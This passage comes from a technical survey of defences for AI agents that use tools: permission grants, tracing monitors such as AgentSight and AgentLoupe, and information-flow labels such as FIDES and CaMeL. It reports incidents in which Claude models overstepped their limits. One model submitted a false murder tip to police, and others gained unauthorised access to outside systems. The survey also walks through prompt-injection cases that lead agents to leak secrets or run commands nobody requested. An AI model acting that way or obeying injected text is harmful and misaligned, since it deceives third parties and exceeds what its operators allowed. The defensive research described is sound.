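| Gateway with the same checks as HCP | 0 | 25 |

Liu built the attacks around the properties that HCP enforces, which makes the perfect scores less impressive. The comparison between approaches is more informative. Declining every risky request stopped most attacks but also 11 of the legitimate tasks. HCP and the gateway did equally well, so where the checks run seems to matter less than which facts they cover. When Liu removed the search for a matching grant from HCP, six attacks succeeded.

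The checks add little time. HCP added about 0.3 milliseconds to a file copy that took 2.3 milliseconds. None of the checks stops an agent from sending a secret it has read to a destination that its grant covers.

### Legitimate work that strict grants blocked

Liu also tested the checks with live models on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks such as paying bills and arranging travel, with hostile instructions hidden in some of the data. The grants allowed every read but only the changes that the benchmark's own solution makes.

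In the first experiment, one of the two models never attempted an attacker's goal. The other, DeepSeek, carried out four attacks when no protection was in place. The gateway blocked all seven of its attempts and HCP blocked all three, but these are too few to estimate reliably how often the checks would fail. The grants also blocked 40 calls unrelated to an attack. In 13 sessions, the model failed a task that it had completed without the checks.

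A second experiment used three other models and 24 new tasks. None of the models attempted the attackers' goals even without protection, so the experiment mainly measured how the checks affected task completion. Without hostile text, the models completed 68 of 69 tasks when unprotected, 60 of 68 with the gateway and 59 of 67 with HCP. The failure rate rose from about 1% to about 12% with either system.

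Making the grants accept different formats for details such as dates, different spellings of cities or different capitalization would not have allowed any of the 241 changes that the checks refused across both experiments. Liu examined these changes and found only one that was equivalent to the expected action. In 219 cases the difference was substantial, such as another date or object, and in 15 the expected solution didn't use that tool at all. The other six remained unclear.

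A task can have several acceptable solutions and the grants came from only one, so a substantial difference isn't necessarily a mistake. In practice, nobody has a correct solution in advance, so real grants would probably have to be broader, and then they might allow some attacks.

### Policies that are too broad or too narrow

| Design | Who writes the policy | If it is too broad | If it is too narrow |
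|---|---|---|---|
| AgentBound | The developer lists capabilities, and the user approves specific folders, variables and sites | The server can misuse everything it has permission to use | Some of the server's functions fail until someone changes the manifest or permissions |
| ConLeash | The user, through prohibitions and answers to prompts | Later calls run without a prompt | The user gets another prompt |
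| Haven | The user, the application or a language model | The tool can cause effects the user didn't want | The client or the sandbox refuses a legitimate call |
| HCP | Whoever issues the grants; in the AgentDojo tests, Liu derived them from the benchmark's solutions | An attacker's call can match a grant | The agent can't complete some legitimate tasks |

AgentBound's split between developer and user helps when the developer is careless, because the user can still refuse a permission. If the developer is malicious, the user is the main safeguard. Haven and HCP avoid asking the user about every call, but leave open who will write a policy that fits each task.

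Policies tend to loosen over time, because users quickly notice when a policy is too narrow and something stops working, but may never notice when it is too broad. Anthropic found that by June 2026 nearly half of active Claude Code command-line users had written a standing permission for shell commands, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these permissions were broad enough to allow almost any program. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

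Of the four designs, only ConLeash was tested to see whether people would choose narrower permissions, and that study had 16 participants. ConLeash offers a permission slightly wider than the current call, which seems promising because the user can avoid repeated prompts without giving the tool unlimited access.

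## How can an agent's actions be traced on a live machine?

A permission limits what a tool may do but doesn't record what it did. Someone who has let the repository tool write to a project folder gets no prompt when it writes there. If they find a damaged file a week later, they will want to know which request led to the damage. SandScope's canaries can't help, because they exist only in tests. On a machine in daily use, the data is real, many other programs are running, and nobody knows in advance which action will matter.

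An auditor can record an agent's actions on a live machine in the application that runs the agent, on the connection between the host and its MCP servers, or in the operating system's kernel. Records from any one of these places have large gaps, so newer monitors combine records from more than one.

### Application traces

Developers can make a host record each step as it happens. The usual form is a trace, which divides a task into spans. A span describes one operation, with its start and end times, the larger operation it belongs to, and details such as the model's name. A simplified trace of the leaked token in the running example might look like this:

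```
invoke_agent coding-assistant
    chat example-model
    execute_tool get_issue
    chat example-model
    execute_tool show_settings
    chat example-model
```

An auditor can tell from this that the model read the issue and then requested the settings, which the developer had not asked for. If the host also saved the text of each result, the auditor could find the stranger's instruction in the first one.

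Traces from different products are hard to compare if each product uses its own names for these details. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for recording what software does, publishes common names. Its *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* lists conventions for model calls, agent operations and MCP, with additions for particular providers such as Anthropic and OpenAI. For a model call, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends a span name made of the operation and the model, as in the lines beginning with `chat` above.

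These conventions are still changing. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, version 1.37 renamed the field that identifies the model's provider, 1.38 added details of tool calls, 1.39 added MCP, and 1.41 made the tool's name a required part of a tool span's name. The project also stopped recording every message as a separate event, because long conversations produced too many events to search. In June 2026 it moved the generative AI and MCP conventions to their own repository, where they still had "Development" status and no official release on 21 August (Wang, 2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*). An auditor who keeps traces for months should therefore record which version produced each one, since a search for the old provider field could miss every newer trace.

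A more serious limit is that a trace contains only what the application reports. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a single shell command can escape this kind of monitoring. The trace records that the agent ran a script, but not the other programs the script may start. The author of a malicious tool also has no reason to add a span for a secret upload.

### Proxies on MCP traffic

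A proxy between the client and the server can copy every MCP message without changes to either program. For a local server, the host starts the proxy, which then starts the server and passes messages in both directions. The record contains the server's tool descriptions and the exact arguments and full result of each call. Because every call passes through the proxy, the proxy can also block calls, as the gateway in Liu's experiments did.

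The proxy works even if the host's developers recorded nothing, but it covers only tools that use MCP. It misses calls to the built-in functions that many coding agents have for editing files and running commands. It also receives the model's tool request without the conversation that led to it. An auditor might find a call to `show_settings` in the log but be unable to tell whether the developer or an issue filed by a stranger prompted it.

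Like any log of MCP messages, the proxy's record also omits what the server does between receiving a call and replying, such as when the PDF converter uploads a document.

### Kernel records and eBPF

The converter can't upload the document without requesting a network connection from the kernel, so a monitor in the kernel can record the attempt. On Linux, such monitors often use eBPF, which lets a developer run a small program inside the kernel. The kernel first checks that the program will finish and will access only permitted memory. The developer then attaches it to a hook, a point in the kernel or in another program, and the kernel runs it each time execution reaches that point. The eBPF program can pass details to an ordinary monitoring program.

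Hooks differ in where they sit and in whether they can stop anything:

- Tracepoints are fixed places that kernel developers provide for monitoring, such as the moment a process starts a new program.
- Kprobes attach to functions inside the kernel, including those that open files or make connections.
- Uprobes attach to functions in ordinary programs and libraries.
- Linux Security Module (LSM) hooks sit where the kernel decides whether to permit an operation. An eBPF program attached there can return a refusal.

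Programs on the first three kinds of hook normally only observe. They record that a process is opening a file, and the kernel then opens it. A monitor could kill the process in response, but the operation might finish first. A program on an LSM hook can block the operation, but it must decide as the process tries to open the file, so it can't wait, as an observing program can, to see whether the process sends the contents anywhere.

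Falco and Tracee, two established monitors, record detailed kernel activity by any program. Zheng and colleagues object that these records don't show why an action was taken. An agent may produce the same sequence of system calls when it writes a data-analysis script as when it writes a malicious program under an attacker's influence.

| Place of recording | What the record contains | What is missing |
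|---|---|---|
| Application | Prompts, replies and tool calls, as far as the developers chose to record them | Anything the application doesn't report, including most of what a tool's own code does |
| MCP proxy | Tool descriptions, arguments and results | Built-in tools, the conversation behind a call, and the server's own use of files and the network |
| Kernel | Files opened, programs started and connections made on the machine | The request behind each action, the content of encrypted traffic, and the work of remote servers |

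### AgentSight

AgentSight, released in August 2025, matches an agent's conversation with its model to the kernel's record of what the agent did. Zheng and colleagues reason that agent software changes constantly, but an agent still has to use the kernel to act on the machine and the network to reach a hosted model. Monitoring at those two boundaries requires no changes to the agent.

Prompts and replies are encrypted when they cross the network, so AgentSight reads them by attaching uprobes to the functions that send and receive data in encryption libraries such as OpenSSL. Those functions handle the text just before encryption and just after decryption. Other probes record new processes, opened files and network connections. To limit the volume, a filter in the kernel passes on events only from the agent and its descendant processes.

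AgentSight then uses three signals to decide which model reply led to which action:

- **Ancestry:** the agent, or a process it started directly or indirectly, performed the action.
- **Timing:** the action came shortly after the reply, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- **Matching arguments:** a filename, web address or command in the reply also appears in a system call.

If the model replies with a command to read `notes.txt`, and 200 milliseconds later a process that the agent started opens that file, all three signals agree and the link is almost certainly right. However, a busy agent may do several unrelated things within half a second, and an action that starts late falls outside the window. Zheng and colleagues therefore overstate the method's reliability when they write that the signals together establish causes definitively.

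Finally, AgentSight gives the linked record to a second language model and instructs it to act as a security analyst. This model explains what seems to have happened and attaches a confidence score.

In the main security test, Zheng and colleagues asked a coding agent to download and build a project whose README led to a web page with a hidden instruction. The agent followed the instruction and sent a system file to an outside machine. AgentSight recorded 521 events, from fetching the page to sending the file, and merged them into 37. The second model gave the sequence a high attack score because the agent's actions did not fit its task. An auditor can read 37 events in minutes, so the reduction is useful even if the auditor doesn't trust the model's score. But the test covered only one attack and included no harmless sessions, so it doesn't show how often the model would raise a false alarm.

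Traces of larger jobs remain hard to read. When AgentSight monitored six coding agents working together, it still had 3,153 events after merging. The trace did show that some agents repeatedly waited for files that others had locked. In another trial, an agent kept calling a web search tool with the same faulty arguments, and the second model identified the loop. An application trace might also have shown this loop, since the failed calls went through the agent's own framework.

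Zheng and colleagues measured how much the AgentSight monitor slows Anthropic's Claude Code, running each task three times with and without it. With AgentSight, understanding a repository took 3.4% longer, writing code 4.9% longer and compiling a project 0.4% longer.

### AgentLoupe

Some actions happen long after the agent has finished. For example, an agent might write a script and schedule it to run an hour later. AgentSight can't link the script's run to the agent, because the scheduler doesn't descend from the agent and an hour is far outside the timing window. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper, presents a monitor that addresses this gap.

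AgentLoupe also reads model traffic at the encryption library. When it recognises a new prompt, it gives the thread that sent it a numbered label. The label then passes from one thing to the next:

1. The agent starts another process, which inherits the label, say 41.
2. That process writes a script, and AgentLoupe attaches label 41 to the file.
3. An hour later, the scheduler starts a process that opens and runs the script. The new process takes label 41 from the file.
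4. The process contacts another machine, and AgentLoupe attaches label 41 to the socket, the kernel's record of that connection.

An auditor suspicious of the connection can look up label 41 and find the prompt that began the sequence. The auditor doesn't need to compare times or filenames, because AgentLoupe stored the link when each step occurred. It keeps the labels in its own tables, so the files and the kernel don't change.

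AgentLoupe starts a new label for each independent prompt so that one hostile file cannot merge every later session that reads it into a single sequence. For example, if a session has already picked up label 41 from a file when the user enters a new prompt, AgentLoupe creates label 42 and records its relation to 41. It also blocks an older label from replacing a newer one, and one session's label from overwriting another's. It records each blocked change so that an auditor can still see the connection.

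Bao and colleagues tried AgentLoupe on two attacks. In the first, a delayed attack, a scheduled script opened a connection that gave an outsider control of a shell. AgentLoupe recorded 165 log entries across five exchanges with the model and traced the connection to the exchange that produced the script. In the second, an agent wrote a hostile instruction into a file that coding agents read for guidance. An agent in a later session read the file and ran a command the user had not requested. AgentLoupe recorded 126 entries and linked the two sessions through the file. A second model then reviewed each record and assigned it threat level 5, with confidence scores of 0.95 for the scheduled script and 0.90 for the hostile instruction.

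These cases are good evidence that labels can survive a delay and a change of session. The claim that AgentSight would have missed both links is based on its design, and Bao and colleagues list a direct comparison on such attacks as future work.

They did compare the slowdown, with five runs per task on one machine:

| Task | AgentSight, measured by Zheng and colleagues | AgentSight, measured by Bao and colleagues | AgentLoupe |
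|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling a project | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |

The two teams used different machines and projects, and small differences may be due to chance. For example, with label copying switched off, compilation appeared to run 0.1% faster with AgentLoupe than with no monitor. Agents also spend much of their time waiting for the model, which makes the monitor's slowdown less visible. Compilation is the harder test because it involves little waiting and many system calls. Copying labels added the most overhead during compilation, about 7.8 percentage points, compared with 4.9 for writing code and 2.8 for understanding a repository, although Bao and colleagues write that compilation keeps this overhead low. Compilation took 24.8 seconds instead of 23, a difference few developers would notice.

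Neither team's case studies include a separate MCP server, so it is unclear how reliably either monitor would link a prompt to what a third-party tool does. Both monitors depend on finding the right functions in the agent's encryption library. AgentLoupe supports two common libraries, and an agent that handles encryption differently would need a different hook. AgentLoupe also recognises prompts by keywords from the formats that OpenAI and Anthropic use, so other formats may need new keywords.

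### Risks the monitor adds

A program that attaches probes to the kernel and to other users' processes normally needs administrator privileges. The auditor therefore watches a tool that has one user's authority with a monitor that has much more. An attacker who took over the monitor could gain access that the tool never had. The eBPF check in mcp-sec-audit has the same drawback.

Privacy is also a problem. Developers who write an application trace can leave out the text of messages, but a probe on the encryption library receives all of it. That may include unpublished code, medical questions or a contract pasted into a prompt. In the running example, the monitor would save another copy of the leaked API token. AgentLoupe stores its records in a database and assembles them into a prompt for the reviewing model. If another company hosts that model, the audit itself sends private text off the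 machine. A careful operator would limit who can read the records, delete them after a fixed period, and store them so that later changes can be detected.

Labels can also spread too far. A backup program that opens one labelled file could take on its label and pass it to every archive it writes. Anyone who then opened an archive would appear to be continuing the agent's work. AgentLoupe lets users set an expiry time for labels and exclude noisy files, but an expiry time short enough to limit false links may also erase the link between the agent and a delayed attack. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured how often labels create false links or miss real ones. Even a correct label proves only contact, since a process may open a labelled file and ignore its contents.

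The second model's verdict needs similar caution. Nobody has shown that verdicts with a confidence score of 0.95 are right 95% of the time. The record the model reads also includes the attacker's text, which could influence its judgement. When attacks are rare, false alarms can far outnumber real ones. If one session in 10,000 contains an attack, a model that catches every attack but wrongly flags 1% of harmless sessions will raise about 100 false alarms for each real one. AgentLoupe's reviewing model lists the events that support each finding so that a person can check them, but this takes time.

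### Recording without review

An agent's unwanted action can stay on record for weeks before the company running the agent notices it. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was testing its Claude Haiku 4.5 model by having it invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. The model filled in the form and falsely wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. Anthropic discovered this on 28 September, 72 days later, and notified the police on 7 October, according to the police statement in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

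Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police also had a record of the submission, which they found in the site's files after Anthropic told them about it. The site had marked the tip as spam, so it never reached an investigator.

More detailed recording might not have exposed the problem sooner. The model's task was to visit websites, so a kernel monitor would have recorded just another encrypted connection. An application trace could have included the form submission, but nothing in the task's rules marked it as forbidden. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out forms in general. A human or automatic reviewer would have had to read the text and recognise it as a false statement to the police.

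The false tip was one of several cases Anthropic published on 9 October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four groups: using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, working around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee, and getting around limits in the model's web-fetch tool. The company says the cases it has found had minimal real-world effects. It shut down the automated process behind the false tip and added a validation step for future tests. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic switched off Claude's internet access in all internal testing until the company's monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

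More serious cases had also escaped notice. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. The search missed some transcripts of tests that had internet access. Anthropic found these in August while preparing material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They recorded a fourth break-in, from January, that no one had recognised for more than six months. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributes that summer's incidents partly to a failure of operational security.

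Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, according to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others as severe. At one minute per transcript, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to read the 9.2 million, so a model has to do most of the reviewing. The result therefore depends on the reliability of both stages. Claude never examined the transcripts that the first stage passed over, and it could have misjudged some of those it did examine.

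A much simpler check, an automatic alert on any successful connection to a public address, might have caught the four break-ins early. In each test, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Any such connection was therefore a fault, regardless of why the model made it, and detecting it would not have required a transcript or a second model's assessment. The alert would not have helped with the false tip, because that test was supposed to use the internet.

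## How can data be followed after the model has read it?

In the running example, a stranger's issue leads the model to request the repository tool's settings. If an auditor had planted a canary in the issue, it would appear in the model's context but not in the call to `show_settings`, because that call contains none of the issue's words. Searching for copied text would therefore miss that the issue caused the call.

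Ordinary taint tracking, which marks whatever a program computes from a marked value, also fails once a language model has read the data. The model computes each word of its output from the whole context, so if any of the context is marked, the tracker would mark everything the model writes afterwards.

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) describes three ways data can get past such trackers. The model may rewrite the data, as when an agent works a patient's diagnosis into a memo in its own words. The data may merely influence a decision, such as which tool to call. Or the agent may store the data in memory and use it days later in another session, whose records have no link to those of the first.

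An auditor can assume that everything the model produces depends on everything it has read. This supports firm guarantees but blocks a lot of legitimate work. Alternatively, another model can estimate which inputs affected the output. This blocks less, but the estimate can be wrong.

### Labels for secrecy and trust

Information-flow control takes the cautious approach. It attaches labels to data, carries them along as the agent uses the data, and checks them before the data may reach a tool, person or destination. Computer scientists developed the idea for ordinary programs in the 1970s. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, adapt it to agents with two kinds of label:

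- A confidentiality label records who may read the data. In the simplest version, data is either public or secret.
- An integrity label records whether the data comes from a source the user can rely on. In the simplest version, data is either trusted or untrusted.

When the model combines several inputs, the result is as secret as the most secret input and as untrusted as the least trusted one. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, write the rule like this:

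(c₁, i₁) ⊔ (c₂, i₂) = (c₁ ⊔ c₂, i₁ ⊓ i₂)

Here c is an input's level of secrecy and i its level of trust. On the right-hand side, ⊔ gives the higher level of secrecy and ⊓ the lower level of trust. A more detailed confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data. If Ana, Omar and Lena may read one document, and Omar, Lena and Piotr may read another, only Omar and Lena may read a summary of both.

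The host keeps a label for the model's context and updates it whenever the model reads something new. In the running example, it would change as follows:

| What the model reads | Label of that item | Label of the context afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's request | Public, trusted | Public, trusted |
| The stranger's issue | Public, untrusted | Public, untrusted |
| The settings, including the token | Secret, trusted | Secret, untrusted |

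Any call the model then requests takes on the context's label. Costa and colleagues give two basic policies for the host to check before a call. A consequential action, such as changing a file, must come from a trusted context. Data may be sent out only if every recipient is allowed to read it. A web-fetch call that carried the token to an outside machine would violate both. Ordinary code compares the labels, so a persuasive instruction can't change the result of the check. Rewording the token wouldn't help an attacker, because the label applies to everything the model writes after reading the token.

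Labels also supply information that the text lacks. *Conflux* (Buckley and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) illustrates this with two documents that have identical text, one written by someone with permission for an action and the other by an attacker. A defence that applies fixed rules to the text alone must treat them alike, so it either allows the attacker's action or refuses the legitimate one.

### Why labelling everything blocks useful work

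A context's label can only become stricter. Once the model has read the issue, the context stays untrusted for the rest of the session. If the developer then asks the assistant to fix the bug, writing the fix is a consequential action in an untrusted context, so the host has to block it or ask for approval.

Conflux has a similar difficulty. Its labels list the people whose information influenced an action, and it allows the action only if all of them have permission to perform it. The stranger is not allowed to read the repository tool's settings, so Conflux would refuse the call to `show_settings`. This directly addresses the confused deputy problem, since the stranger gains no extra permissions by acting through the agent. But the stranger is not allowed to change the project's code either, so Conflux would also refuse the bug fix.

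Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that Conflux never lets an action exceed the permissions of anyone recorded as influencing it. The proof assumes, among other things, that the record includes everyone whose information reached the model. They make no claim about how much useful work an agent could still do.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

One way to keep the context trusted is to prevent the model that chooses actions from reading untrusted text. Simon Willison proposed the dual-LLM pattern for this in 2023. A planning model reads only trusted input and can request tools. Untrusted text goes to a separate, quarantined model that has no tools.

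Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, combines this separation with labels. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. The planning model reads the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of the Python programming language.
2. An interpreter, which is an ordinary program, carries out the plan and makes the tool calls.
3. When the plan needs a fact from an untrusted document, the interpreter gives the document to the quarantined model and stores the answer in a variable.
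4. Each variable carries a record of where its value came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function examines the arguments and their records, then allows or refuses the call.

For the request to look into an issue, the plan might be:

```
issue = get_issue(214)
summary = ask_quarantined_model("Describe the bug", issue)
show_user(summary)
```

Only the quarantined model reads the hostile instruction. The instruction can make the summary wrong, but the plan contains no line that requests the settings, and nothing in the issue can add one.

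Even when every step of a plan is correct, an attacker can still supply it with bad data. Suppose the plan looks up a colleague's email address in a chat channel and sends a message to that address. Someone who can post in the channel might get the plan to use a different address, and the message would go to the wrong person. The policy check can prevent this by refusing any recipient whose address came from an untrusted source.

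Nikolaou and colleagues extend CaMeL with CaMeLoT, a program that checks every path through a plan before the plan runs. For example, a security team might require approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. If some path reaches that step without approval, CaMeLoT describes the path to the planning model, which can repair the plan. CaMeL alone would detect the problem only on reaching the forbidden step, perhaps after a long and expensive analysis.

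Planning without reading the results suits predictable tasks better than open-ended ones. A developer investigating a bug often has to read the report before deciding what to do next. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that designs of this kind completed up to 30% fewer tasks on AgentDojo, the set of simulated tasks Liu used to test grants. That figure covers both CaMeL and FIDES, the system Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft.

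### FIDES

FIDES lets the planning model work step by step and read some results along the way. It hides a result only if reading it would make the context's label stricter. In a list of emails, for instance, the planner might see the trusted fields but only a variable name in place of each untrusted subject and body.

The planner can pass a variable to a tool without reading it, or have a quarantined model extract something from it. It can also read the variable itself, but it then takes on the stricter label, which limits what it may do afterwards.

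Sometimes the planner needs to learn a little about hidden data before it can continue. Suppose a user asks the agent to create a calendar event if any recent email proposes a meeting. The quarantined model reads the emails but can answer only yes or no. The user's policy may let the planner act on that answer, because the senders can influence the planner's decision by just one bit. An attacker could still cause a false "yes", but couldn't use the answer to give the planner new instructions.

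FIDES guarantees what Costa and colleagues call explicit secrecy, which means that secret data doesn't flow directly to anyone not allowed to read it. This is weaker than noninterference, which guarantees that what observers receive doesn't depend on data they aren't allowed to see. Suppose an agent books a public meeting room only when a secret file mentions layoffs. The booking contains nothing from the file, but anyone who knows the rule can infer that the file mentions layoffs. Preventing such leaks would mean forbidding almost every publicly visible action after a tool has read secret data, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

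They tested FIDES on AgentDojo with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

With the policies in force, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks on average than the ordinary agent, and about 16 points more when both used OpenAI's o1. With GPT-4o, however, FIDES did not outperform the ordinary agent on travel tasks. Many of these tasks use tools that are allowed to run in an untrusted context, so the policies did not hinder the ordinary agent there, while GPT-4o struggled to use FIDES's variables. Switching from GPT-4o to o1 raised FIDES's travel score from 41%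 to 68%.

Attacks succeeded 152 times against the ordinary agent without policies and never against either agent with policies. This count excludes attacks that only changed the wording of a response, which the policies permit. Costa and colleagues also marked every field that the benchmark's attacks use as untrusted, so no attack could arrive through a field trusted by mistake, as could easily happen in a real deployment.

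### Asking for approval less often

These results may overstate the drawbacks of labels. Kolluri and colleagues, a team that includes several of FIDES's designers, point out that earlier tests gave the protected agents no human help and let the unprotected agents act freely. In practice, unprotected agents often stop and ask before every consequential action. In February 2026 the team proposed also counting how many approvals an agent needs. A host with labels has to ask only about calls that fail the policy check.

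The Prudentia agent adds three things to FIDES. The planning model receives the policies and the current labels, so it can look for a plan that complies. It must give a justification before opening a hidden variable. It can also ask the user to endorse untrusted data, which means declaring it trusted. If a user wants the agent to carry out ten tasks listed in an email, endorsing the email once replaces ten separate approvals.

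With OpenAI's o3-mini, the agents completed these shares of AgentDojo's tasks without any approval:

| Agent | Tasks completed with no approvals |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action | 24.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | 59.1% |

When the agents could request unlimited approvals, Prudentia with o4-mini completed 73.2% of the tasks and needed an average of 19.2 approvals across the successful ones. FIDES completed 75.7% and needed 36.8. Prudentia needed about half as many approvals but completed slightly fewer tasks.

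The experiments assume that users approve legitimate actions and stop harmful ones. That assumption is doubtful, because Anthropic found that only 13.6% of testers refused a clearly dangerous command. Endorsement also lets a careless answer do more harm, because one "yes" makes a whole email trusted, including any hostile instruction in it. Users may pay more attention if they are asked fewer questions, but the experiments didn't involve real users.

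### Labels that last beyond one request

An agent with memory can read something harmful today and act on it tomorrow. Girrens and Wang give the example of a user who asks an agent to find an invoice on Monday and pay it on Tuesday. If an attacker has put a different bank account in the invoice, the agent may send the money there without disobeying the user.

SPA, a system published in August 2026, saves each result with its label. The planning model writes one complete plan per request without reading the saved data. It sees only a description, such as the kind of data and the reason for saving it. On Tuesday the plan would retrieve the invoice along with its "untrusted" label. If the payment tool requires trusted input, SPA rejects the whole plan before any tool runs.

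SPA also labels decisions. Suppose a plan pays a bill only if an untrusted email contains the word "urgent". The amount and the account may be trusted, but the email determines whether the payment happens, so SPA treats the payment as untrusted. It can do this because its plans use a small language in which every condition is explicit.

Girrens and Wang tested SPA with the small model GPT-5.4 nano on AgentDojo and on their own version of it, which splits each task into several requests.

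| Measure | Without label checks | With label checks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, single request | 53.0% | 29.0% |
| Attacks that succeeded, single request | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Tasks completed, several requests | 62.5% | 35.3% |
| Attacks that succeeded, several requests | 0.3% | 0.2% |

In the single-request test, the label checks prevented four successful attacks out of 949 and reduced the number of tasks the agent completed by nearly half. The checks ended about 53% of runs by rejecting the plan, usually because it passed a tool's untrusted output to an action that required trusted data.

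The test was a poor measure of what the checks prevent, so it may make them look less worthwhile than they are. The attacks mostly tried to give the agent new instructions through tool results, but the planner never reads those results, so it can't follow the instructions. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the attacks hardly test harmful data that lies dormant in memory, like the false account number. They also didn't test an agent without SPA's planning method, so it isn't clear how much of the low success rate is due to SPA and how much to the model.

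Hiding saved data from the planner was less of a problem. When a request needed a result saved by an earlier one, its plan retrieved that result 89.9% of the time with label checks and 95.4% without them.

### Estimating what influenced the model

NeuroTaint, which Cai and colleagues published in April 2026, tries to work out whether particular data really affected an action. It examines an agent's records after the run:

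1. It builds a graph of the data the agent read, the tools it called and the items it saved in memory. The graph carries over from one session to the next.
2. For each call to a sensitive tool, it compares the arguments with every source that could have reached them. It looks for planted markers and shared wording first, then for similar meaning, which it measures by converting both texts to lists of numbers.
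3. If it finds no match, it asks a second model whether the agent would have made the same call if the source had contained something neutral.

In the running example, NeuroTaint would check whether the agent would still have requested the settings if the stranger's issue had contained nothing of interest. If not, the issue probably caused the call, even though the two share no words.

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, a collection of 400 scenarios they built for 20 agent frameworks. In 200 of the scenarios, data from an untrusted source reached or influenced a sensitive tool. NeuroTaint found 187 of these flows and raised 16 false alarms, for an F1 score of 0.928. FIDES found 108 and raised 106 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.522.

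That comparison puts FIDES at a disadvantage, because FIDES is designed to block calls that might be unsafe. It treats any path from source to tool as a potential risk, whereas TaintBench tests whether data actually travelled along the path. On InjecAgent, an older benchmark about unsafe actions, the two systems scored almost the same.

NeuroTaint's own score may also be inflated. The system counts two texts as related when their similarity exceeds a threshold, which was 0.60 for ordinary comparisons but 0.95 under the policies for safe control scenarios. An auditor of a real session wouldn't know in advance which threshold to use, and might get more false alarms.

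The errors show how hard it is to follow data through a model. In ten of the 13 missed flows, the data's meaning had faded after repeated rewording or storage in memory, and the other three flows affected only the agent's choice of action. Most of the false alarms came from output that only shared a topic with the source, or that the model could have produced from general knowledge. The second model also answers a hypothetical question, and Cai and colleagues warn that its confidence scores are not calibrated probabilities. Because NeuroTaint works after the fact, it can explain a leak but not prevent one. It added an average of only a quarter of a second per run.

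Estimates become less reliable as an agent summarises its own summaries. Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *Memlineage*, present a memory system that estimates how strongly each saved item influenced the next. An item inherits the untrusted label only if every link back to an untrusted source is above a chosen threshold. In one of their tests, the first link had a strength of 0.9 and each later link was 30% weaker than the one before:

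strength of link K = 0.9 × 0.7ᴷ⁻¹

The fourth link has a strength of about 0.31 and the fifth about 0.22. With a threshold of 0.30, the untrusted label would last through four summaries and disappear at the fifth, after which the agent could use the data for a sensitive action. A lower threshold would preserve the label longer but also restrict more harmless memories. Ouyang and Hou's proof that the label persists assumes that every estimate stays above the threshold, which nothing guarantees.

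### Combining labels with a model's judgement

Some designs use fixed rules to decide when a check must happen and a model to make the judgments that depend on meaning. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) presents FlowSeal, which is meant for personal assistants that hold private records and talk to other people. FlowSeal labels each record by its owner, and a program outside the assistant's conversation intercepts every attempt to write or share something. When necessary, a separate model compares the proposed text with the protected records and decides whether the text would reveal anything in them.

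Someone talking to the assistant can't persuade it to skip this check, because the assistant doesn't decide when the check runs. The separate model could still misjudge a subtle disclosure. In tests with eight kinds of attack, 0% to 3.3% of the protected items leaked. The assistant completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks. With the best of the other defences, it completed 75.9%. Shim and colleagues did not try to defend against prompt injection, so these results concern people who try to extract secrets through conversation.

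Another approach is to estimate which messages influenced a response, delete the rest, and run the model again. Costa and colleagues cite this as a way to avoid overly strict labels. It is sounder than trusting the estimate alone, because the model generates the new response without reading the deleted messages. If the estimate was wrong, the main risk is a worse answer. *PACE* (2026) reports that RTBAS, another system with labels, asks the user when automatic screening can't determine whether a data flow is safe.

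### When the tool's own code is untrusted

Most of these designs protect non-malicious tools from hostile data. Kolluri and colleagues state that they assume the tools' code can be trusted, and FIDES, CaMeL and FlowSeal make the same assumption. A malicious repository server could still send the token straight to the server's author, because the token would never enter the model's context and the host would have no label to check.

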